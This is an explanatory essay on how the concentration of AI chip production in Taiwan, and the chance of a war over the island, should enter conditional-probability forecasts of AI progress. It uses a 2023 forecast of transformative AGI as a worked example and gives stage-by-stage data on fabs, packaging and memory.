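# Chip Supply Concentration and War Risk in Forecasts of AI Compute and Progress

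## Chips, Taiwan and conditional probability: the background

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems, which in turn depends on a steady supply of specialised chips. Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to the New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. That figure covers high-end chips of every kind, including phone processors, so it is only a rough guide to the share of AI chips made there. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out force, so people who forecast AI progress often assign some probability to a war that cuts off the chips. The chance that war disrupts AI progress before a given deadline is hard to state as a single number because it depends on where chips are made in the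 year the war starts. A war that would stop most production today might stop much less of it once large factories run elsewhere. The location of the factories may also affect how likely a war is.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through a long series of firms before anyone can train a model on it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces the whole process. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google first design the processor, using software that comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Such companies usually don't own fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, so they send the design to a foundry, a company that runs fabs for other firms' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). AI processors are leading-edge chips, which are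 logic chips that need the newest manufacturing processes.

The fab depends on its own suppliers. To print the finest circuit patterns, it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. It also needs other companies' machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, as well as very pure gases and chemicals. Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. One type of machine cannot replace another, so a fab with nearly all of its equipment may still be unable to make chips.

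The fab produces a bare piece of silicon, which is of little use for AI without memory beside it. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, which stacks memory chips to feed the processor data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory in one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers, and a data-centre operator supplies the network, power and cooling.

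Epoch AI stresses that an AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits total output. Packaging held production back in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. Processor wafers were a softer limit in those years because AI firms could outbid phone and laptop makers for the production lines they share.

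Any count of where chips come from therefore has to cover each production stage separately. Marciniak points out that a second chip designer adds little safety if both designers rely on the same foundry or packaging line. Likewise, a new fab outside Taiwan adds very little protection if its wafers must go back to Taiwan for packaging. Forecasters can usefully distinguish two states of the world. In a concentrated world, most AI chip output depends on one region exposed to war. In a dispersed world, enough of every production stage lies outside that region for substantial output to continue. A country could spend a great deal on fabs without achieving dispersion, because the other stages must also be covered.

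Building a new chip factory, or fab, takes years. According to Will Hunt of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, a company first secures land and permits, then spends a year or more building the shell and perhaps another year installing equipment and proving that it works. A large fab can hold some 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections to power, gas, water and other supplies, according to Semiconductor Digest. The same article reports that going from permitting and design to first wafers takes 38 months in the United States, while a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. Some of the delay comes from the special permits required for chipmaking chemicals and gases, which CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* examines.

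Other estimates are longer, mostly because they start from an earlier point or end at a later one. In remarks quoted by SemiWiki, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to the start of production, with labour problems and soaring costs, though according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, the company hopes to build later ones there in about two. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that the total for the coming generation is five to seven years, starting with the invention of the manufacturing process.

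The chip supply of the early 2030s therefore depends largely on what companies are building or planning now. TSMC is expanding both abroad and in Taiwan, so the island could remain indispensable for years even as production elsewhere grows. In that same July 2026 call, Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, for packaging plants as well as fabs, and said that TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan.

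### The dispute over Taiwan and the forms a conflict could take

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China claims it but has never governed it. Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government reminded Beijing of this after a speech by China's president, Xi Jinping. In the speech, on 12 November 2026, Xi said that "reunification" must happen. He called for it to happen peacefully and did not mention force, which China has never renounced, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and does not support its independence, but it is the island's main security partner and a major supplier of its weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support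 Taiwan Independence in Meeting With Xi*. It is uncertain whether American forces would fight for Taiwan, and much of the risk of a larger war depends on that.

"War over Taiwan" can mean several things. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, clearly defines the milder forms. A quarantine is an operation led by coast guard and other law-enforcement forces to control sea or air traffic. In one of the brief's scenarios, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules", demands advance declarations from every cargo ship bound for Taiwan, and has its coast guard stop one or two vessels in a week while the navy waits further out. Food and medicine could keep flowing. The aim is to show who controls the island's trade, and China could end the operation and declare success.

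In a blockade, China's navy and air force encircle all or part of Taiwan to cut its traffic sharply, and in harsher versions they lay mines or fire missiles. In an invasion, China lands troops to occupy the island. In a wider war, the United States and perhaps its allies fight China directly, which could grow out of any of the other scenarios. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* (2025) adds subversion at the mild end, but political pressure from within would not obviously interrupt chip production, so it matters less here.

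Each scenario would affect chip supply differently. Under a quarantine, the fabs could keep working, but Chinese inspectors would control their exports. A blockade would threaten imports as well, including liquefied natural gas. Taiwan's largest terminal for the gas is near Kaohsiung, the port that CSIS treats as the most valuable target for controlling the island's trade. An invasion could wreck fabs or scatter the engineers who run them, and recovery would then take years after the fighting stopped. A wider war might reach South Korea, where much of the memory industry is, or Japan, which supplies wafers and chemicals, so production considered safely dispersed in a blockade of Taiwan may not be safe in a regional war.

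One of these conflicts could also turn into another. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* raises the possibility that China would escalate a blockade to an invasion if Taiwan refused to give in or if American forces intervened. A forecaster therefore cannot add the chance of a blockade to the chance of an invasion to get the chance of either, because futures with both would be counted twice. It is also unsafe to use an estimate for a blockade in a model of what an invasion would destroy. Every forecast needs to specify its war event, meaning the particular conflict it covers, and a date by which that conflict must begin.

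### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

An example with invented numbers introduces the probability concepts that the rest of the argument needs. A company buys AI chips from two packaging plants, A and B, and can stay in business as long as one of them works. Each plant has a 10% chance of a long stoppage in the coming year. That 10% is a marginal probability, meaning the chance of an event regardless of what else happens. The chance that both plants stop is 10% times 10%, or 1%, only if a stoppage at one plant doesn't change the chance of a stoppage at the other.

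Now suppose that the plants stand in the same town and share a power line. Most of what stops one will stop the other. Out of 100 equally likely versions of the year, the count might look like this:

| | Plant B runs | Plant B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A runs | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Plant A stops | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Each plant still stops in 10 years out of 100, exactly as before. But in the 10 years in which A stops, B stops in 8, so the conditional probability that B stops, given that A has stopped, is 80%. The joint probability, the chance that both events happen, is 8 in 100, or 8%. The general rule is

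P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which here gives 10% × 80% = 8%. Multiplying the two marginals gave 1%, too low by a factor of eight. The shortcut works only when the events are independent, that is, when learning that A has stopped leaves the chance that B stops where it was.

The shortcut's 1% could instead be too high. If the town had a single emergency generator and always used it to keep one plant running when the other failed, the two would never stop together. The company can't tell which situation it is in from the two 10% figures alone, so it has to know something about the town.

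The same goes for a forecaster of AI progress, who has to consider the state of chip production, war, and derailment, meaning a disruption that pushes an AI milestone past the forecast's deadline. The forecaster needs a chance of war for each state of chip production, and then a chance of derailment given both war and that state. Estimating the three separately and multiplying them assumes that war is equally likely whether chip production is concentrated or dispersed, and that a war does the same harm to AI progress in either case. The second assumption is plainly doubtful. The first may be wrong too, though it is much harder to say in which direction.

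### The war-risk link and the damage link

The war-risk link is the effect of concentration on the probability of war. The best-known claim about it is the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. In Infobae's version, Beijing would hold back from invading. According to Mickle, when White House officials briefed American chip executives in 2021, the executives similarly asked why Xi would take Taiwan when doing so would damage China's own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them that states do seize territory even when doing so harms their economies. His reply shows only that economic harm does not always deter invasion. Concentration might even make war more likely by giving the rival powers something more to fight over. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US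 silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that the shield could become a trap for the United States.

If war is more common in futures where chip production has dispersed, dispersal isn't necessarily the cause. It might have weakened Taiwan's silicon shield, or companies might have moved their factories because they saw a war coming. A forecaster who only wants a probability can use the pattern in either case. But a government deciding whether to subsidise new fabs needs to know which explanation is right, because its fabs would change the chance of war only in the first case.

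The damage link is the effect of concentration on the compute lost if war occurs. Its direction is much less controversial, because a war can remove more of the supply when more of it lies in the war zone. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the loss can be so large compared with the value of the missing part. If an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, its price can double with little effect on the total. But if the input disappears and nothing can replace it, production stops, and so does all later production that depends on the product.

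If the silicon shield is real, concentrating chip production in Taiwan would make war less likely but more damaging to AI, while new fabs abroad would reduce the damage but make war more likely. Whether concentration raises the expected loss of compute depends on the sizes of these two effects. If concentration halved the chance of war but tripled the compute lost in one, the expected loss would be one and a half times as large as with dispersed production. If it only doubled the compute lost, the two effects would cancel.

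Even if the expected loss of compute is the same in both worlds, the chance of derailment may differ, because it depends on whether a milestone is reached by a deadline. A modest loss of compute might delay the milestone by some months without missing the deadline, while a loss twice as large might push it past the deadline. In that case, derailment would be more likely in the concentrated world, where wars are rarer but more damaging.

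## The 2023 forecast that raised the question

The problem of fitting a war probability to an assumption about chip production came up in 2023, in an argument over one forecast. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, was holding an essay contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, called this "transformative AGI" and gave it a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had studied semiconductor physics for his doctorate.

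The authors still expected a great deal of progress. AGI that outperformed people but cost more than they do would not meet their definition of transformative AGI, and neither would cheap AGI with large gaps in its abilities. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. As a prediction about AI, their essay is now mostly of historical interest, and readers disputed much of it at the time. But it lays out its treatment of war in enough detail to check, which few forecasts do.

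### Ten factors and their product

The forecast splits the milestone into ten events, all of which must happen, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The right-hand column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
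| Researchers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies massively scale up production of chips and power | 46% | 1.06% |
| Human regulation causes no derailment | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself causes no derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
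| War causes no derailment | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics cause no derailment | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions cause no derailment | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five events in the forecast are things that people have to invent or build, and the estimated chance that all five happen is 1.06%. The last five are disruptions that the world has to avoid. The estimated chance of avoiding all of them is 38%, which lowers the total to 0.40%.

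The essay multiplies conditional probabilities, so its method allows for the dependence between factors that several readers raised as an objection. The authors had clearly thought about some of that dependence. In the online discussion of the essay, Sanders said that their forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46% if they had made it in isolation. They raised it because a world expecting cheap, capable AGI would build fabs and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also adjusted the probabilities of disruption, assuming that a world on the way to transformative AGI runs a higher risk of war.

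### Where the 70% for war came from

The war factor combines two estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war before the deadline, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043. The chance of derailment by war is then

40% × 75% = 30%,

which leaves the 70% in the table. If the risk were the same every year, a 40% chance over twenty years would be about 2.5% a year.

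To reach the 40%, the authors started from existing forecasts of war and raised them for a world close to AGI. Their main example of a severe war was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and their argument that it would do heavy damage relied on the island's place in the chip industry. They cited Taiwan's 92% share of the most advanced chipmaking in 2019 and wrote that TSMC made all of the advanced AI chips. They expected that an invasion would typically cut TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years.

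One reader found the reliance on TSMC odd, because Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Nvidia had recently used it to make graphics processors. The reader also couldn't tell how much of the 30% came from the loss of TSMC and how much from the chance that an invasion would grow into a global war. The distinction matters because moving fabs out of Taiwan would help much less in a world war that cut investment and trade everywhere.

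### The objection about chip production

The table's fifth row assumes that companies have massively scaled up chip production. The eighth row comes after it, so its 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war should assume that the scale-up is under way. A critic in the discussion argued that it doesn't, because a 30% chance of derailment is reasonable if the chip supply stays concentrated in Taiwan but unreasonable if supply is on track to grow massively, when Taiwan would probably matter far less.

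Sanders called this a great criticism and wrote that their odds were perhaps too high because "we're too anchored to today's distribution of production". He also clarified that the first five rows of the forecast give the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the last five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that would otherwise reach it. This makes the objection harder to avoid, since such a world is by definition building the necessary chip factories.

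The authors raised the chance of war to reflect a world near AGI, but they still based their estimate of the damage on a world in which Taiwan made nearly all of the most advanced chips.

The objection has its own gap, because chip production can grow without becoming less concentrated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AGI needs ten times the chip output of 2023. If Taiwan makes 90% of that larger total, a war that stops its fabs leaves only 10% of the required output, about what the whole world produced in 2023. If Taiwan makes 30%, the same war leaves 70%.

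Companies could plausibly expand in Taiwan or abroad, and TSMC is doing both, with new capacity in Taiwan and Arizona. A massive expansion would strain Taiwan's supply of land, electricity and engineers, so some of it would probably have to go abroad. A bigger industry could also have less slack. Sanders imagined a 2035 in which Nvidia, by then the world's biggest chip designer, already fills the production lines at both TSMC and Samsung. If TSMC's fabs stopped, Nvidia could not shift its orders to Samsung, because Samsung would have no spare capacity.

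The critic was right that the 75% depends on an unstated condition, but wrong to treat the fifth row as supplying it. That row covers how many chips companies make, and a forecaster also has to consider where they make them. For example, if spreading out chip production cut the chance that a severe war causes derailment from 75% to 25%, and the chance of war stayed at 40%, the war factor would rise to 90%.

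### How much the total changes

Correcting the war factor hardly moves the authors' conclusion. Even if war could never derail AI at all, so that the factor were 100%, the total would rise only from 0.40% to

0.40% ÷ 0.70 = 0.57%.

Setting all five disruption factors to 100% would raise the estimate to only 1.06%. The estimate is low because of the first five rows, especially the 16% for running costs.

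Removing the war factor matters much more to a forecaster who is optimistic about the rest of the table. If the other nine factors multiplied to 80%, the forecast would be 56% with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% war factor and 80% without it, a change of 24 percentage points. Their own forecast rises by less than a fifth of a point, although both increases are about 43% in relative terms. Anyone who uses the 70% from their essay in a more optimistic forecast is relying on it far more heavily than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did.

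### The multiple-stage fallacy

The critic called the essay a central example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", and the complaint about chips was one instance of that wider charge. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes his account of the error, in which the first and most important mistake is to multiply absolute probabilities where conditional ones are needed. Someone estimating the probability of a late stage has to imagine a world where every earlier stage has succeeded and ask what else would be different there. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a world they have only imagined.

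His main example is Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and badly underestimated his chances. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* discusses the same race as of late March, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That figure implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market price, 90% for the last stage might have sounded overconfident.

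People also tend to give moderate probabilities when they are unsure, and multiplying many of these together quickly produces a small number. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%. A forecaster who is a little too cautious at every stage can end up too low by a factor of three, even if each estimate looks reasonable. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), posted eight days after the essay, claims that the method gives systematically low answers, though its author was only about 75% confident of its claims.

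It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Kaufman thought it was premature to call it a fallacy, since Yudkowsky had based the case on two examples: Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Nobody can check the cryonics estimate yet. The formula is sound for any number of stages, provided that every event is necessary and every probability is conditional on the earlier events.

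The authors anticipated the charge and answered it by asking anyone who suspected the method to name a path to AGI they had missed or a probability they had set too low. The chip objection meets that request without relying on a general distrust of multiplying many probabilities. It identifies one factor and the earlier event that its estimate fails to take into account.

### War as a delay

Another commenter, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that war belonged in the product. He argued that a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI harder to achieve but not impossible. AGI could still arrive by 2043 after several setbacks, he said, so a forecaster should add the setbacks together and see whether the total is too large. He compared the essay's method to asking how likely the sum of five random quantities is to be above its average, and answering 1 in 32 because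 each quantity must be above its own average. If the quantities follow the usual bell curve, the right answer is 1 in 2, because high values can make up for low ones.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had never treated war as making AGI impossible. Their 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, and they thought that most wars would not. The 75% in their estimate allows for a severe war that does not delay AGI past that date. He said they expected more derailment than Christiano did because they thought transformative AGI was so difficult that, if it came by 2043 at all, it would probably come near the end of the period. If it were easier and could come early, it would be much harder to derail.

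If the milestone would otherwise arrive at a random time in the ten years before the deadline, and a war before then delays it by three years, it misses the deadline in 30% of cases. If it would otherwise arrive in the last five years, the same delay makes it miss in 60%. Sanders gave a rough figure in the same range, saying that losing TSMC would cause a delay of a few years, which might mean a 50/50 chance of missing 2043.

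His 50/50 is lower than the essay's 75%. To reach 75% in the same simple model, the war would have to delay the milestone by almost four years if it was due in the final five years, or by seven and a half years if it was due in the final ten. The two figures needn't conflict, because the 75% covers severe wars in general, and some of those would do more damage than stopping TSMC. But if 50% is nearer the truth, the chance of derailment by war is 20% rather than 30%, even if no fabs are relocated.

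The critic who raised the chip objection had also used the late arrival to argue the opposite. The critic reasoned that if the first five events have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then if they do happen by then, they will most likely happen just before 2043, leaving hardly any time for a war to derail anything. That would be true if the disruptions came after the first five events, but in Sanders's reading they come before. A war in 2038 can delay a milestone due in 2042, and the later the milestone is due, the shorter the delay needed to push it past the deadline.

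Christiano's underlying point still holds despite this reply. The 75% depends on the length of the delay and the time to spare. Sanders guessed, "without much thought", that the chance of transformative AGI by 2053 might be 3%, and he mentioned recovery from rare setbacks among the benefits of ten extra years. A forecaster who has a later deadline or expects AGI sooner can't use the 75%.

### Shocks that speed AI up

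Each of the five disruption factors can only lower the total, because none can exceed 100%. The critic thought this lopsided and proposed a forecast that allows for "rerailment", an extreme event that puts a world back on track for AGI by the deadline. The three candidates were an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligent AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. The following calculation uses an invented 5% chance for each.

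- The chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens is the product of the first five rows, about 1%.
- The chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is on track is the product of the last five rows, about 38%.
- The chance of at least one rerailment in a world that is off track is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, about 14%.
- The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is then 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38, about 14.2%.

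The result is more than thirty times the paper's 0.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the off-track worlds because there are so many of them. Even if each rerailment had only a 1% probability, the total would be around 3%.

These numbers probably overstate rerailment, as the critic partly admitted. In the forecast, most worlds that are on track would meet the deadline only narrowly, while many of the others would miss it by decades. A gain of three years would therefore rescue very few of the worlds that are off track, although a delay of the same length can derail one that is on track. There is also some double counting. Two of the three rerailments are early AGI rapidly speeding up progress and investment, and Sanders said elsewhere in the discussion that the estimates already assumed both. He still accepted the general point, saying that he and Allyn-Feuer had not set aside any probability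 for such events and that it was very reasonable to do so and get a much higher answer.

Another reader applied the same thought to war, suggesting that a great-power conflict over Taiwan could raise the chance of transformative AGI. The essay gives the harm from such a conflict its own row but counts any benefit only in the other rows, if at all. When Sanders asked how likely a war was to have this effect, the reader guessed perhaps 20%, higher for a war that begins by about 2030 and close to zero for one that begins in 2041, when a crash programme would have almost no time left to work.

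## How concentrated AI chip production is, stage by stage

The 92% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited for Taiwan dates from 2019, but newer figures are similar. Mickle gives 90% for high-end chips, and The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* gives more than 90% for leading-edge chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said 97% at Davos in January 2026, which Mickle calls a slight overstatement of industry estimates. None of these figures measures Taiwan's share of AI processors, packaging or memory.

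### Why the quoted figures differ

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. The names no longer measure anything on the chip, but analysts use them to define which chips are leading-edge. The 92% figure is Taiwan's share of factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nm, and a different cut-off would give a different share. Other figures are for TSMC rather than Taiwan. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, credits the company with over 90% of the most advanced chips. The distinction hardly mattered to forecasters in 2019, but it matters now because TSMC has been making 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024.

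Taiwan's share of all chips is much smaller. Mickle reports that it makes about a third of the basic chips in products such as cars, tractors and pacemakers. Hart gives TSMC 69.9% of the foundry market in 2025, but that is a share of revenue, so expensive chips count for more. It also excludes companies that mainly make chips they design themselves, such as memory firms.

The share for AI processors is probably higher than any of these, at least outside China. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft all depend on TSMC's fabs, according to Hart. When an analyst asked Wei in July 2026 about the various AI processors, he answered that "all of them are in TSMC". The main exception is China, where US export controls have pushed Huawei and others towards domestic fabs that are one or two generations behind.

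Taiwan's own share is TSMC's share minus whatever Arizona makes. TSMC reports quarterly wafer revenue by process rather than by site, but this still allows a rough check. According to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), 3 nm chips brought in 33% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips 8%, and the 5 nm family 28%. For now, TSMC makes 3 nm and 2 nm chips only in Taiwan. Arizona's 4 nm output belongs to the 5 nm family, so even if Arizona had made every chip in that family, Taiwan would still account for 41 of the 69 percentage points of revenue from these processes, or 59%. The real figure must be far higher, since Arizona has one working fab and Taiwan has many. A reasonable guess is above 90%.

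### The other stages

| Stage | Where it happens | Exposed to a war confined to Taiwan | Exposed to a war that reaches South Korea and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | Mostly Taiwan; some in South Korea and the US | Most of it | Nearly all of it |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly Taiwan | Most of it | Most of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea | A small part | Most of it |
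| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | The Netherlands | None | None |
| Server assembly | Several countries, mainly in plants of Taiwanese companies | Part of it | Part of it |

American production has helped least with packaging so far. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that when TSMC's Arizona fab finished its first wafer of AI chips for Nvidia, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The Straits Times column described the same arrangement in April 2026.

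There is also little spare packaging capacity. Wei said in the TSMC call that it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would relieve some of the load. Hart reports a projection that TSMC's output of CoWoS packaging will rise from 360,000 wafers in 2024 to 810,000 in 2027, with Nvidia holding about 60% of the capacity. Hart doesn't trace the projection to a source, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

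The nationality of the three memory suppliers doesn't reliably show where they make their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and make most of their high-bandwidth memory at home. Micron is American but has large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan, so a forecaster who counted its output as American would overstate how much memory production would survive a regional war.

A company's nationality can also be a misleading guide to where servers are assembled. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build most AI servers, but some of their plants are in Mexico and the United States. Assembly is easier to move than a fab because it needs far less specialised equipment. It still depends on many parts, however, and Hart counts 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone.

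### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and its blind spot

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is a share in percent. One supplier with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers give 100. Squaring makes a large supplier count for much more than several small ones with the same total. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

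The index is normally used for companies, but it works for countries too. For leading-edge logic in 2019, take Taiwan's 92% and assume for simplicity that South Korea made the other 8%. Then

HHI = 92² + 8² = 8,464 + 64 = 8,528.

This is close to the maximum, as one would expect. But the index treats every country as a separate source of supply, and a war may not. Compare two invented ways of spreading out production:

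| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | United States | HHI | Share lost if war stops output in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 3,400 | 100% |
| World B | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5,200 | 40% |

World A would lose all of its supply in a regional war, even though its lower index makes it look better diversified than World B. Both worlds would lose 40% in a war confined to Taiwan. One fix is to treat all the countries inside the war zone as one supplier before squaring the shares, which raises World A's index to 10,000 and leaves World B's at 5,200.

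The index can also be too alarming. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so that stage scores 10,000, yet a war over Taiwan wouldn't touch its Dutch factory. Since the worry is about war rather than monopoly, a simpler measure is better: the share of each stage that lies outside the war zone. If the stages are in balance before the war and nobody has spare capacity or stocks, then

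output that can continue ≤ the smallest outside share of any stage.

With 40% of processor wafers but only 10% of packaging outside the zone, at most 10% of AI chip output can continue, and more fabs in Arizona would not raise that limit.

### What companies are building outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona campus is the largest project. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes a plan for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Only one of the fabs was in production when Donald Trump attended a groundbreaking there in December 2026. The schedule for the next fabs comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and from TSMC's October investor call, as summarised in 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The date for Japan comes from Focus Taiwan.

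| Fab | Process | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 | IBTimes UK |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 | 聯合新聞網 |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm class | Equipment due in September 2027; output in 2028 at the earliest | Chen and 周 |
| Arizona 4 | 2 nm class | Site preparation in July 2026 | Chen |
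| Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 | Focus Taiwan |

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is already operating, but it makes older kinds of chips, such as those for image sensors. Its plant in Dresden, Germany, is for chips used in cars and industrial equipment. Neither adds to the supply of AI processors, though both raise the share of TSMC's total capacity outside Taiwan.

Other companies' American plants could matter as well. Jacobs reports that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and has announced a campus in Ohio that could cost $100 billion. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Amkor's plant and TSMC's own packaging plants are the projects most likely to end the need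 to ship American-made chips back to Taiwan for packaging. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026.

A factory in Texas can't substitute for TSMC as soon as it opens, because customers need time to switch. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told investors that switching foundries takes about five years, since the customer has to learn the technology, make test chips and then wait for capacity. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, but his estimate fits the long lead times elsewhere in the industry. Forecasters should therefore count Samsung's or Intel's capacity only to the extent that AI companies already have designs running on it.

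The headline figures for TSMC's investment in Arizona are pledges, and they can easily be counted twice. By March 2025 TSMC had promised $165 billion, and it added $100 billion in July 2026. Wei announced $100 billion again at the December ceremony, where Trump put the total at $365 billion. Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* repeated that figure, but TSMC then told AFP that the total was still $265 billion, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). When asked in July when the company would spend the extra $100 billion, Wei said there was a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market.

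TSMC production in Texas is even less certain, so forecasts of output should not include it yet. TSMC is studying the state, and Hindustan Times reports that it has told officials there that a property-tax reduction would decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab. It is also discussing Terafab, a chip complex planned by Elon Musk's companies. Musk has said that his companies would run the site and might sublet part of it to TSMC, but Wei insists that TSMC must operate any fab it uses (张, 2026, *台積电法说会*).

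### Taiwan's export rule and the 2026 trade terms

Taiwan's government reviews its chipmakers' large investments abroad and can hold back the newest technology. In late 2025, officials described the test as "N-2", meaning that a process may go abroad only when Taiwan has one that is two generations newer. The rule is open to interpretation because people disagree about what counts as a generation. When Arizona starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will have 2 nm and probably A16, the process that follows it. Arizona will then be two generations behind if A16 counts as a new generation, but only one behind if A16 is a derivative of 2 nm, as Jacobs describes it in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*.

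TSMC has started its newest processes in Taiwan, close to the engineers who develop them. It introduced 3 nm there in 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona. For 2 nm, which went into production in Kaohsiung at the end of 2025, the gap could fall to under three years if the third Arizona fab opens on time. That would still be a long delay for AI companies. For now, Arizona can make Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which use a 4 nm process, but not the newer Rubin processors, which need 3 nm.

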